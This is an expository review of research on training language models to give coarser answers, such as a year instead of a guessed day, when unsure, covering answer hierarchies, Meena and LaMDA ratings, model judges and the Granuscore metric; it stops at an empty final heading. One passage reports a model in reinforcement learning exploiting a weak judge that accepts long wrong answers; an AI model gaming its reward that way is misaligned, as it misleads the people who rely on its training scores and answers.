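# Training language models to give coarser answers when they are unsure

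## Why a coarse answer can be better than a guess or a refusal

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. People use these models to look up facts, but the models sometimes state false facts as fluently as true ones. Some of these errors come from giving too much detail. Many factual questions have several correct answers that differ only in how specific they are. A date can be given as a day, a year or a century, and a place as a city or a country. A model may get the coarser answer right and the finer one wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models answer only in as much detail as they can support, at first by processing the answers afterward and more recently by training the models themselves.

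*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "When was Einstein born?" Suppose a model answers it twenty times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The answers disagree about the day, and some about the month, but all of them give the year as 1879. (The true date is 14 March 1879.) Einstein is too famous for this to be a hard case, but the pattern does occur. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) reports that ChatGPT 3.5, asked in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born, answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, each time in 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right.

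A model in this position has four options.

The model can guess the day and say, "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879." A correct guess would fully answer the question. But if the most common date appeared in only three of the twenty answers, that suggests about a 15 percent chance of being correct, and the reader can't tell this from the sentence. Here the year is right but the day is wrong, so the statement is false. Yona and colleagues found that models tend to answer this way by default, and ordinary grading encourages it by scoring a wrong answer no lower than a blank.

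The model can hedge by saying "Einstein was probably born on 10 March 1879." A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt without changing the claim. It warns the reader, but Ellinger and Groh point out that the reader cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A reader who needs only the year now has reason to distrust it, even though all twenty answers give the same year. The hedge also leaves the wrong day in place for anyone who needs the full date.

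The model can abstain by saying "I don't know." This avoids giving a false date, but it also withholds the year. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that also includes expressions of uncertainty. For dates and places, it helps to distinguish refusals from hedged answers, because a hedged answer still contains a date or place that can be wrong.

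A model that is unsure which day Einstein was born can answer "1879" instead of guessing the day or refusing to answer. Ellinger and Groh measure how much of the full date's information such an answer gives. They start from a window of a thousand years, which they count as no information. Naming the year narrows the window by a factor of 1,000, and naming the day narrows it by a further factor of 365. On a logarithmic scale, the year gives 0.539 of the information in the full date, and "nineteenth century" gives 0.180. These figures depend on the choice of a thousand years and don't account for why the person wants the answer. The year is as useful as the full date for checking whether Einstein was alive in 1880, but it is no use for filling in a calendar of birthdays.

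The year can also be wrong. Ellinger and Groh sampled twenty answers from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and all twenty gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898. He was born in 1893. Dropping the day from such an answer would still leave the wrong year. Coarsening means replacing a detail with a broader statement that the detail implies. When agreement among samples is used to measure confidence, an estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right, coarsening removes only the details that vary between samples. An error that the model repeats every time remains. A model can also coarsen and hedge together, and "probably 1879" would be a reasonable answer when even the year is slightly uncertain.

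### Granularity and specificity

The answers "10 March 1879" and "1879" differ in granularity, the level of abstraction at which an answer names a thing. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five sentences about the same event. The finest is "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego". The next two replace San Diego with California and then the United States, and the last two replace Tony Hawk with "a skateboarder" and then "a sportsman". All five are true, but the last would be of little use to anybody. The example also shows that one sentence can have several granularities at once, since the person and the place can each be made coarser independently.

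An answer hierarchy is a set of correct answers to a single question, ordered from finest to coarsest. The calendar provides one for dates, but for a question like "Who wrote this book?" somebody has to construct one, such as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist", "a novelist".

Specificity, the amount of detail a statement gives, is easy to confuse with granularity. Ellinger and colleagues compare "The skateboarder won the competition" with "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record." The second sentence is more specific because it adds a fact, but its granularity is the same because it still calls the person a skateboarder and the event a competition. Likewise, "Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955" is more specific than "Einstein was born in 1879", but both give dates only to the year. The distinction matters when training a model on either property, because a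 model can become more specific by adding clauses, and this doesn't settle whether it should name the day or only the year.

The person asking cares about how far a correct answer narrows down the possibilities for them. This is the answer's informativeness, and neither property is quite the same thing. A finer answer is usually more informative, but this also depends on the asker's purpose and prior knowledge, as the birthday calendar shows.

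The idea that the right level of detail depends on the purpose is older than language models. Ellinger and colleagues trace it to Jerry Hobbs, a computational linguist who argued in 1985 that intelligent reasoning needs descriptions of the world at several levels of granularity and the ability to switch between them. For example, a road is a line to someone planning a trip, a surface to someone driving on it, and a surface with depth to a driver who has just hit a pothole.

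Hobbs was concerned with reasoning, but for conversation the usual starting point is the philosopher Paul Grice. He held that people normally cooperate when they talk, and he set out the rules, or maxims, that cooperative speakers follow. Two of them apply to the example of Einstein's birthday. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the first maxim of quantity as "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second maxim of quality as "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A speaker with partial knowledge cannot always obey both. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them would like to visit a friend on the way. Asked where the friend lives, the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is less informative than the traveller needs, but Grice explains that anything more precise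 would have gone beyond the speaker's evidence.

So the listener learns both the region and that the speaker cannot name the town. In principle, "1879" has the same advantage, but it works less reliably there. Grice has another maxim of quantity, against saying more than the occasion requires, and a year is a normal reply to a question about when somebody was born. A reader who sees "1879" may conclude that the model could not give a reliable day, or only that the answer was kept short.

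### What people do when they are unsure

Psychologists have studied the same choice in human memory, where they call it control over grain size. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes a witness who cannot say that an accident happened at 5:17 but can say that it happened between 5:00 and 5:30. It also recounts an experiment in which people recalled a filmed robbery, some soon afterwards and some after 40 days. About 90 percent of the statements were correct in both cases, but after 40 days people stayed accurate by describing things more coarsely, so accuracy alone did not show that they had forgotten details.

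Goldsmith and colleagues proposed a simple rule for how people choose how precise an answer to give. A witness asked when something happened tries the nearest minute, then the nearest five minutes, then ten, and stops at the first answer they feel, say, 90 percent sure of. To test the rule, the researchers had students answer each question at two fixed widths (for instance, a three-year and a ten-year interval for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title) and then choose which answer to submit. The students chose the finer answer a little over half the time. About 90 percent of their choices fit a rule of submitting the finer answer when their confidence in it passed a single threshold, and that threshold fell when the experimenters paid more for correct fine answers. This suggests that people adjust their precision to what they are paid for, and training would ideally get a model to do roughly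 the same.

The rule breaks down when a person knows very little. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would have to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be reasonably sure of being right, and people do not talk like that. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second threshold, a minimum of informativeness. They let 24 students answer with intervals of any width. If confidence were the only constraint, the students could have widened their intervals on the hard questions until they were as accurate there as on the moderate ones. Instead, 63 percent of their answers to the moderate questions were correct, compared with 37 percent of their answers to the hard ones. They gave up accuracy rather than sound uninformative. Ackerman and Goldsmith argue that answering "don't know" resolves this conflict, and that seems right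 for models too, since a coarse answer is better than abstention only if it still tells the person something.

Listeners can also favor precision over accuracy. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) report a study in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety percent preferred the first, although they were told that the true number was 159, which only the second range contained. Their preference is defensible, since the first range missed by only nine and the second was too wide to be much of an estimate. Still, it shows that people may not welcome a coarse answer even when it is correct.

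### How training changes a model's answers

Training changes a language model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is. To make a model answer "1879" instead of guessing an exact date, training has to make the year more probable and the guessed date less probable. There are three common ways to do this.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct training method. The trainer supplies questions with example answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of an answer more probable after the words before it. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to imitate them. If the examples contain exact dates that the model never learned, they may teach it to produce exact-looking dates in general. Several studies surveyed by Wen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increases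 the risk of fabrication. Too many examples of "I don't know" make the model refuse questions it could have answered. Examples of coarse answers are hard to choose because the right level of detail differs between models. One model can reliably give the day of an event, while another can give only the century.

Training on preference pairs replaces the single example with two answers to the same question, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model so that the new model does not drift too far from it. Judges might prefer "1879" to "10 March 1879", or to "I don't know". The model learns to give whatever kind of answer the judges prefer, and judges with the same tastes as Yaniv and Foster's participants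 would often choose the precise but wrong date.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score may come from a check against a reference answer or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. The algorithm also needs a baseline to compare scores with, because 0.5 is a good score on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from an additional network trained to predict the expected reward, and it limits how far any single update can shift the model's probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps this limit but replaces the additional network with the average score of a group of answers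 that the model writes to the same prompt.

Suppose the group consists of two wrong days, one "I don't know" and one "1879". On the scale that Ellinger and Groh use to evaluate answers, but not to train, an error scores −1, an abstention 0 and a correct year 0.54, so the average is about −0.37. "1879" is 0.91 above the average and becomes more probable, while the two wrong days are 0.63 below it and become less probable. "I don't know" also becomes more probable, because the wrong answers pull the average below 0. (GRPO normally divides these differences by the spread of the scores, which changes their size but not their order.) If all four answers had been wrong days, every score would have equalled the average and the comparison would not have changed the model. Training can reward the year only if the model sometimes writes it unprompted, and a model that nearly always gives a full date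 will seldom do so.

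## Earlier training for informative and engaging answers

To reward a model for answering "1879" instead of guessing the full date, a trainer needs a score that measures more than correctness. Chatbot researchers built such scores years before anyone proposed scoring granularity. When Ellinger and colleagues suggest training models with Granuscore, their automatic measure of granularity, they cite four earlier papers as precedents. Only one, on Google's LaMDA, describes using ratings of replies to train a model. The other three used their scores to evaluate a model or to choose which fact it should mention. Ellinger and Groh cite the same four papers more carefully, as part of work that "evaluates or optimizes" properties of responses. The four papers show how a score can favour empty answers and how far training on ratings can change what a chatbot writes.

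### Why Meena's raters scored specificity

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot that Google researchers trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To measure how humanlike Meena was, the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge its replies. Workers first used common sense to decide whether a reply made sense in context, and answered no if anything seemed confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other conversations, so it is less specific than "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies to get the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

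They added the second question because a chatbot can pass the first by saying almost nothing. To demonstrate this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a conversational model from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39 percent of DialoGPT's were, so DialoGPT had the higher average of the two scores, 51 percent to 35 percent.

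Nobody trained GenericBot, but it shows the kind of reply that training on sensibleness alone would encourage. Adiwardana and colleagues mention that entrants in Turing test contests, where a program tries to pass for a human, often make their programs vague on purpose to avoid detection. A reward for correctness alone would also encourage vagueness, since a model asked when Einstein was born could safely answer "some time in the last thousand years".

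Averaging the two percentages only partly fixes the problem, because GenericBot still gets half of its sensibleness score while saying nothing specific. Multiplying them would have given it zero. Specificity was also harder to judge, with crowdworkers agreeing 66 percent of the time about specificity and 76 percent of the time about sensibleness. People are often generic too. When humans replied to the same fixed prompts, 94 percent of their replies were sensible but only 69 percent were specific.

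The researchers trained Meena only to predict the next word in real conversations, not to raise its SSA. Versions that predicted better also had higher SSA. In live conversations, differences in prediction accounted for 93 percent of the variation in SSA between versions. The full system reached 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for humans.

Adding detail could still cause errors. At each turn, Meena generated 20 candidate replies with some randomness and sent the most probable one. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that more randomness favoured rare words, such as relevant names, but could also make wrong words too likely. Less randomness gave safer, less specific replies. They also reported that other researchers had added components to control specificity directly, which sometimes led to implausible replies.

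### How LaMDA turned ratings into training data

LaMDA was a later Google model with up to 137 billion parameters, compared with Meena's 2.6 billion. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept both of Meena's questions and added a third, whether the reply was interesting. They had found that a reply could pass the first two and still be poor. For example, a chatbot asked "How do I throw a ball?" might explain that you pick the ball up and then throw it, which makes sense and is specific to the question but is unhelpful. Crowdworkers marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful.

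Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other workers rated each reply. A reply counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five said yes. Workers could mark a reply as specific only if they found it sensible, and as interesting only if they found it specific.

The researchers used these ratings in two ways. They first fine-tuned LaMDA to predict the ratings that a reply would get, so that the same model could write candidate replies and score them. Before LaMDA answered a user, the system discarded any candidate whose predicted safety was too low (the researchers had collected separate ratings for safety). It ranked the rest by the following sum and sent the best one:

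3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a favourable rating. The researchers chose the weight of three because it worked well in practice. Even with this weight, the formula can favour risky replies. A dull reply that is certain to make sense scores 3. A reply that is sure to be both specific and interesting if it makes sense scores 5*s*, where *s* is its chance of making sense. That is more than 3 whenever *s* is above 0.6, so the formula would choose a lively reply with a 65 percent chance of making sense over a dull one that certainly does. This may be acceptable in casual conversation, but it would be a poor rule for stating facts such as dates of birth.

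The second use was closer to ordinary training. The researchers had LaMDA score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well on safety and quality, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples selected by their ratings, not reinforcement learning.

In a final stage, the researchers taught LaMDA to look up its claims with a search tool. The results for the largest model were as follows.

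| Percentage of replies | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning for quality and safety | After also learning to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Backed by a known source, among replies that make factual claims | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Backed by a known source, among all replies | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

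Specificity rose by 27 points in the first stage. Without fine-tuning, making the model almost 70 times larger raised it by only about 3 points, from 46.5 to 49.8. However, the first stage combined fine-tuning with ranking candidate answers, so some of the 27-point gain may have come from the ranking.

On this test, pressure to be specific and interesting did not increase the model's unsupported claims, though one might expect it to. As a rough check, the last two rows together imply that the share of all replies making a factual claim that no known source supported fell from about 30 percent before fine-tuning to 24 percent after the first stage and 23 percent at the end. The first stage also included training for safety, which may have helped.

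Nearly a quarter of replies is still a lot, and some of these claims are hard to spot. When one of the researchers asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft added that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. A rater who didn't know art history could easily have marked the remark as sensible, specific and interesting. In this case LaMDA's search stage found no support for the claim and replaced it with a sourced one, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. A model that answers from memory cannot look up a replacement, so it has to drop the doubtful detail or replace it with something coarser.

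### Interest and engagement

A reply can be interesting without prolonging the conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues say they tried to maximise interestingness separately from the model's ability to get the user to keep interacting. The distinction matters for training because a company can measure how long people keep talking much more easily than it can check whether they learned anything true.

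XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot optimised for long-term engagement, suggests that a chatbot can be engaging even if its replies often aren't sensible or specific. Volunteers who talked to it for Adiwardana and colleagues reported that it showed empathy and personality, but crowdworkers judged only 45 percent of its replies sensible and 17 percent specific. The average, 31 percent, is below GenericBot's 35 percent, but the tests differed, because GenericBot replied to fixed prompts and XiaoIce held live conversations. XiaoIce was also at a disadvantage because the researchers could not reset it between conversations and could use only a limited version. Still, its generic replies had what the researchers call "a fun personality", which may be enough to keep people talking. Adiwardana and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Abigail See and colleagues, in which chatbots were almost as engaging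 as people but did not come close to seeming as human.

Thoppilan and colleagues also acknowledge that their safety ratings of single replies do not capture delayed harms, such as a user becoming dependent on a chatbot. They add that people tend to bring social expectations to humanlike systems, even when they know they are talking to a machine. A user may therefore like a reply for its manner, so approval is weak evidence that its details are right.

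### From human raters to model judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *Enhancing Coherence and Interestingness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Onozeki and Inaba, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make chatbots more interesting. The chatbots draw on sentences from Wikipedia. In a conversation about Harry Potter, for example, a chatbot might mention that J. K. Rowling wrote the books, or that they have sold more than 500 million copies.

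Their method first keeps the facts that are relevant to the conversation. GPT-4o then rates each fact five times as "not trivia" (0), "trivia" (1) or "good trivia" (2), where good trivia is an interesting fact that is unusual, unexpected or unique. The chatbot writes a reply around the fact with the highest average rating. If GPT-4o judges that the reply would derail the conversation, the chatbot tries the next fact. The method uses the ratings only to choose among facts while the chatbot is running and doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, although Ellinger and colleagues describe the paper as introducing interestingness "as a training signal".

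The gains in interest were small. Onozeki and Inaba tested two existing chatbots on familiar and unfamiliar topics. In these four comparisons, human raters found the new replies more interesting in 42 to 53 percent of pairs and the original replies more interesting in 39 to 41 percent. Making replies more interesting is difficult partly because people disagree about what is interesting. Three people who rated the same facts barely agreed beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.115, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a model trained on one person's ratings could easily bore someone else. GPT-4o's ratings correlated moderately (0.46) with the average of the three people's ratings.

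Because every fact the method uses comes from Wikipedia, favoring the more surprising one carries little risk of choosing a false one. A model answering from memory generates its own candidate facts, and the most surprising of them may well be surprising because it is wrong.

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer from memory and found that training them on richer answers had a drawback. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on different mixtures of two datasets. LFRQA contains long human-written answers full of niche knowledge, and LIMA contains answers chosen to be generally helpful. They then had each model write 500 short biographies.

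To score truthfulness, they split each biography into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact, and measured the percentage that an automatic fact-checker could verify. To score helpfulness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the new model won, with each tie counted as half a win. They instructed GPT-4o to consider depth and level of detail, but added, "Do not take correctness into consideration."

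The model trained on a tenth of LFRQA scored 56.5 for truthfulness and 22.1 for helpfulness. Adding LIMA raised helpfulness to 34.7 but lowered truthfulness to 51.0. With all of LFRQA, adding LIMA raised helpfulness from 15.6 to 26.3 and lowered truthfulness from 50.2 to 46.8. An evaluation that measured only helpfulness would have shown a clear improvement in both cases.

They also tried the opposite and trained models on less informative answers. To find which claims in the examples Llama was unsure of, they used a measure called claim conditioned probability, which considers the other words the model might have written at each point in a claim. Suppose that after "Einstein was born in" the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "1879", 0.2 to "1880", 0.1 to "1878" and 0.1 to "Ulm". The measure excludes "Ulm", because a birthplace does not contradict a birth year, and divides 0.6 by 0.9, the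 total for the three years, to get 0.67. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these values for all its words. If the model was certain of every other word, the uncertainty is 0.33.

Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of claims from the examples and had GPT-4o join the rest into new answers. Models trained on these answers were significantly more truthful but significantly less helpful, in the statistical sense. The drop in helpfulness is not surprising, because the judge rewarded detail and ignored errors. Wu and colleagues also removed each uncertain claim completely, so if a birth date was doubtful, the answer would lose the birth year too. Coarsening the claim would keep the year and might reduce helpfulness less, but they did not test this.

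Their own solution, called UNIT, keeps the full answer and trains the model to add a list of claims it is unsure of. This is more useful than hedging with "probably" because the list identifies which claims are in doubt. The answers stayed about as truthful and helpful as before, but the lists were not very accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 50 and 55 percent. Even with the best possible cut-off, the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62 percent, so much of the problem lies in detecting errors.

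In this study too, the judge only evaluated the models. By 2026 some developers were using judges' scores in training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese family of models, describes using a model judge to build preference data for direct preference optimization. The judge gives each response a score from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. A judge that fails to detect that "10 March 1879" is the wrong birth date for Einstein may rate it as more specific than "1879" and no less accurate.

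A model judge can err in other ways. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on factual questions in which GPT-4o gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers, and that the model in training may learn to exploit this, which is a case of reward hacking (raising the reward without serving its purpose).

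Model judges can also weigh the qualities of a reply differently from people. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a user who greets a chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, the *Star Wars* character. One reply plays along, and the other explains that it comes from an AI. People and models both judged the first more interesting and the second more open about its limits. But six of seven people chose the first reply overall (the seventh chose neither), while 12 of 21 model judges chose the second. Replacing people with models can therefore reverse which reply training favours, although this single case, which the researchers picked because it was contested, does not show that model judges generally favour candour.

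### What carries over to granularity

For Meena's raters, "specific" meant fitted to the conversation. They would have marked "14 March 1879" as specific because it answers the question about Einstein and would fit few other conversations. They would presumably have marked "1879" as specific for the same reason, and perhaps even "the nineteenth century". Thoppilan and colleagues give "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" as an example of a specific reply to someone who loves Eurovision, although it does not name a single song. Ellinger and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that answers at the wrong granularity can reduce user satisfaction, but this kind of rating can hardly distinguish an answer that gives the day from one that gives only the year.

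The older sense of specificity is still used in current judging. *J-Zero* (2026) prompts a model judge to look for "specificity to the actual situation" when the user wants advice, but to put factual accuracy first when the user wants an explanation. That division makes sense for granularity too, because generic advice is usually bad, while a coarse date may be the best answer a model can honestly give.

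Ratings of interest and detail come closer to measuring granularity, because a finer fact is often more surprising or more thorough. But they mostly reward a model for saying more, and a granularity reward must sometimes favour a coarser answer. A granularity reward also needs information that the earlier raters did not. A rater can tell from the conversation alone that "That's nice" is generic, but not whether a model that answered "10 March 1879" knew the date or guessed it. A score based only on the text, such as Granuscore, therefore needs to be combined with a check of the answer or an estimate of the model's confidence.

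## Measuring how coarse an answer is

A person can easily tell that "1879" is coarser than "14 March 1879", but training requires making such judgements automatically for thousands of answers to all kinds of questions. Researchers have tried three methods: looking up the answer in an answer hierarchy, computing a score from its wording, and asking a language model which of two answers is finer.

### Answer hierarchies

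Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions, each with an answer hierarchy. They started from EntityQuestions, which other researchers had made by putting facts from the public database Wikidata into templates such as "Where was [X] born?" Yona and colleagues dropped templates whose answers were already coarse, such as those asking for a continent, and kept sixteen.

Each question came with one correct answer, which became the finest level. The coarser levels came from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. It was given Wikidata's short descriptions of the answer and of the person or thing in the question, and told to list answers from finest to coarsest. It was also told to stop before trivial answers, such as "a writer" for "Who wrote the book X?", which anyone could give without knowing the book. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex"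 and "England". Questions have 2.9 answers on average.

The database alone does not give a sensible order, which is a reason to use a language model to choose the levels. Ellinger and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark that derived its order from Wikidata relations and ranked Mexico as finer than Colombia.

About 30 percent of names matched several Wikidata entries (there are Berlins in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland), and the researchers took the entry with the lowest identification number, which was sometimes the wrong one. For "Who performed Orbit?" it was a motorcycle manufacturer. They used a language model to flag such mismatches and removed 1,409 questions. They then checked 124 of the remaining questions by hand and found no false answers, but 6 percent of the examples included a trivial answer, and 9 percent had answers in the wrong order, such as "a public university" before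 "a public university in Utah".

To score a model's answer, a program compares it with each level, starting from the finest, and stops at the first level that shares enough words with it. An answer that matches any level counts as accurate. If it matches level *i*, its informativeness is

exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

where λ controls how quickly the score falls as answers get coarser. With λ set to 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" would score 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.

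Yona and colleagues used these scores to test PaLM 2 models from 2023. When PaLM 2-L gave its most probable answer, 49.5 percent of answers matched the finest level, 5.6 percent matched only a coarser level, and 44.9 percent matched no level. The 5.6 percent would have been much larger if the model had usually given a coarser answer when it was unsure. When the researchers combined several sampled answers into one, counting coarser matches added nearly 20 points instead of 5, which shows that the model often did know a coarser answer.

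Matching words is a crude way to decide whether an answer is correct. Tilly Armstrong died in Carshalton, which is in London, but the nearest entry in her hierarchy is "London Borough of Sutton". The answer "London" gets an overlap score of only 0.40 out of 1, so a strict threshold may count it as wrong. Comparing meanings doesn't solve the problem. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare each answer with the finest correct one, and it barely distinguished correct coarse answers from wrong ones. PaLM 2-L's answers averaged 0.83 when they matched the finest level, 0.28 when they matched only a coarser level, and 0.26 when they were wrong.

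A hierarchy can also omit a valid answer. Ellinger and Groh had an annotator judge 136 answers to GRANOLA-EQ questions using only the hierarchy, then search the web where the hierarchy was not enough. The annotator used a web search to check 12 of the answers and changed the verdict on 8 of them.

Another weakness is that the formula treats every step as equally large. It counts "Essex" as one step coarser than "Westcliff-on-Sea" and "an economist" as one step coarser than "Friedrich Hayek", though "an economist" leaves thousands of people to choose from. The level of an answer also depends on what else PaLM 2-L listed. Ellinger and colleagues counted 487 appearances of "England", of which 198 were at the coarsest level, 2 at the finest and the rest in between.

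Yona and colleagues add that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and often be right. This is a small problem for evaluation but a larger one for training, because a reward for coarse matches would also reward lucky guesses.

Some hierarchies in this literature rank answers by completeness rather than granularity. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) combines GRANOLA-EQ with questions that have several answers, such as which awards Barack Obama has received, and ranks complete lists above partial ones. A longer list is more specific, but it names each award at the same granularity.

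### Dates and places

Coarseness is easiest to measure for dates, because the calendar defines the levels and the size of each step, but none of GRANOLA-EQ's sixteen question templates is about when something happened. Ellinger and Groh wrote a rule-based program that finds the date in an answer and derives the coarser dates it implies. For example, "14 March 1879" yields March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.

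They also replaced the fixed steps of GRANOLA-EQ with the logarithmic scale from the first section, which works for places as well as dates. If there are *N*₀ possibilities before the answer, *N* after it, and *N*\* after the finest possible answer, the answer's share of the full information is

log(*N*₀ / *N*) / log(*N*₀ / *N*\*)

For dates, *N*₀ is a thousand years. For places, it is 1,092, the number of cities in the data on the births and deaths of famous people. A typical country contains 32 of these cities, so naming the country gives log(1,092 / 32) / log(1,092), or 0.505.

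| Date given to the | Share of information | Place given to the | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.180 | Continent | 0.181 |
| Decade | 0.360 | Country | 0.505 |
| Year | 0.539 | Region | 0.796 |
| Month | 0.733 | City | 1 |
| Day | 1 | | |

This improves on counting levels because the step from continent to country is larger than the step from region to city. But it still uses one average for each level, so "Monaco" gets the same 0.505 as "the United States", even though Monaco leaves far fewer cities to choose from.

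Places are also harder to process than dates. The word "Munich" doesn't show that the city is in Bavaria, so Ellinger and Groh trained a small language model to pick out place names, then looked these up in Wikidata. In a check of 25 answers about places, 21 were right at both stages. When Ellinger and Groh reviewed 25 answers about dates, the program had handled all of them correctly.

Such errors can change the result of an experiment. In a separate check of 40 answers, the lookup made four mistakes, all in answers from models before fine-tuning. Ellinger and Groh then reviewed their saved results and corrected 442 answers. Fine-tuning had appeared to improve Gemma's score on places, but after the corrections the original model had the better score.

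Wikidata's precision is a further limitation. If Wikidata records only the year of an ancient ruler's death, a model that gives the month gets the full penalty for an error, even if historians know the month and the model is right.

### How Granuscore works

Somebody has to prepare a hierarchy for every question, or at least for every kind of question. Granuscore, which Ellinger and colleagues distribute as a Python package, needs only the text of the answer. It gives the five sentences about Tony Hawk from the first section these scores:

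| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.32 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.34 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.77 |
| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.53 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.60 |

The program first extracts the noun phrases, such as "Tony Hawk" and "San Diego", and drops words like "was" and "in".

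An embedding model then turns each phrase into a point in a high-dimensional space. Most embedding models put phrases with similar meanings close together, but the distance between two phrases does not show which is more general. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrained such models on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Each training example consists of a concept, its parent (the next more general concept) and a third concept that is not its parent. Training penalises the model unless the concept is closer to its parent than to the third concept. It also penalises the model unless the parent is closer than the concept to the centre of the space by a set margin.

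Over many examples, general concepts move towards the centre and specific ones move outwards. "Electronic device" ends up near the centre, "computer" farther out and "laptop" farther still. The space is hyperbolic, so distances grow exponentially towards the edge. This leaves room for the specific concepts, which far outnumber the general ones.

Distance from the centre is a rough measure of granularity. Granuscore refines it by comparing the phrase with 999 anchors, a fixed set of randomly chosen Wikidata entities. Boosted decision trees turn these distances and similarities into one number. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to a certain anchor exceeds some value, and each new tree corrects errors left by earlier trees. Ellinger and colleagues trained the trees on 6,702 questions from GRANOLA-EQ, after rescaling every hierarchy to run from 1 (finest)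 to 4 (coarsest).

The program then converts the number into a percentile by comparing it with the numbers for about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A phrase that scores 30 is coarser than about 30 percent of those nouns. A sentence's score is the average score of its noun phrases. For longer texts, the program averages the lowest-scoring 80 percent of sentences, so that a few very general ones don't raise the average too much.

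Averaging over noun phrases makes the score depend on what else the sentence mentions. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raised the score of a sentence with two noun phrases by 11 points, so the score of the place itself must have risen by about 22. In a sentence with ten noun phrases, the same change would raise the average by only about 2 points.

Adjectives affect the score too. In another of the researchers' examples, changing "the small Italian café" to "the café" raised the score by 8 points, and changing "a warm milk drink" to "a drink" raised it by 6. Granuscore therefore partly measures what this report calls specificity. A text in which the program finds no noun phrases gets a score of 100, as if it were the coarsest possible answer.

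### How well Granuscore performs

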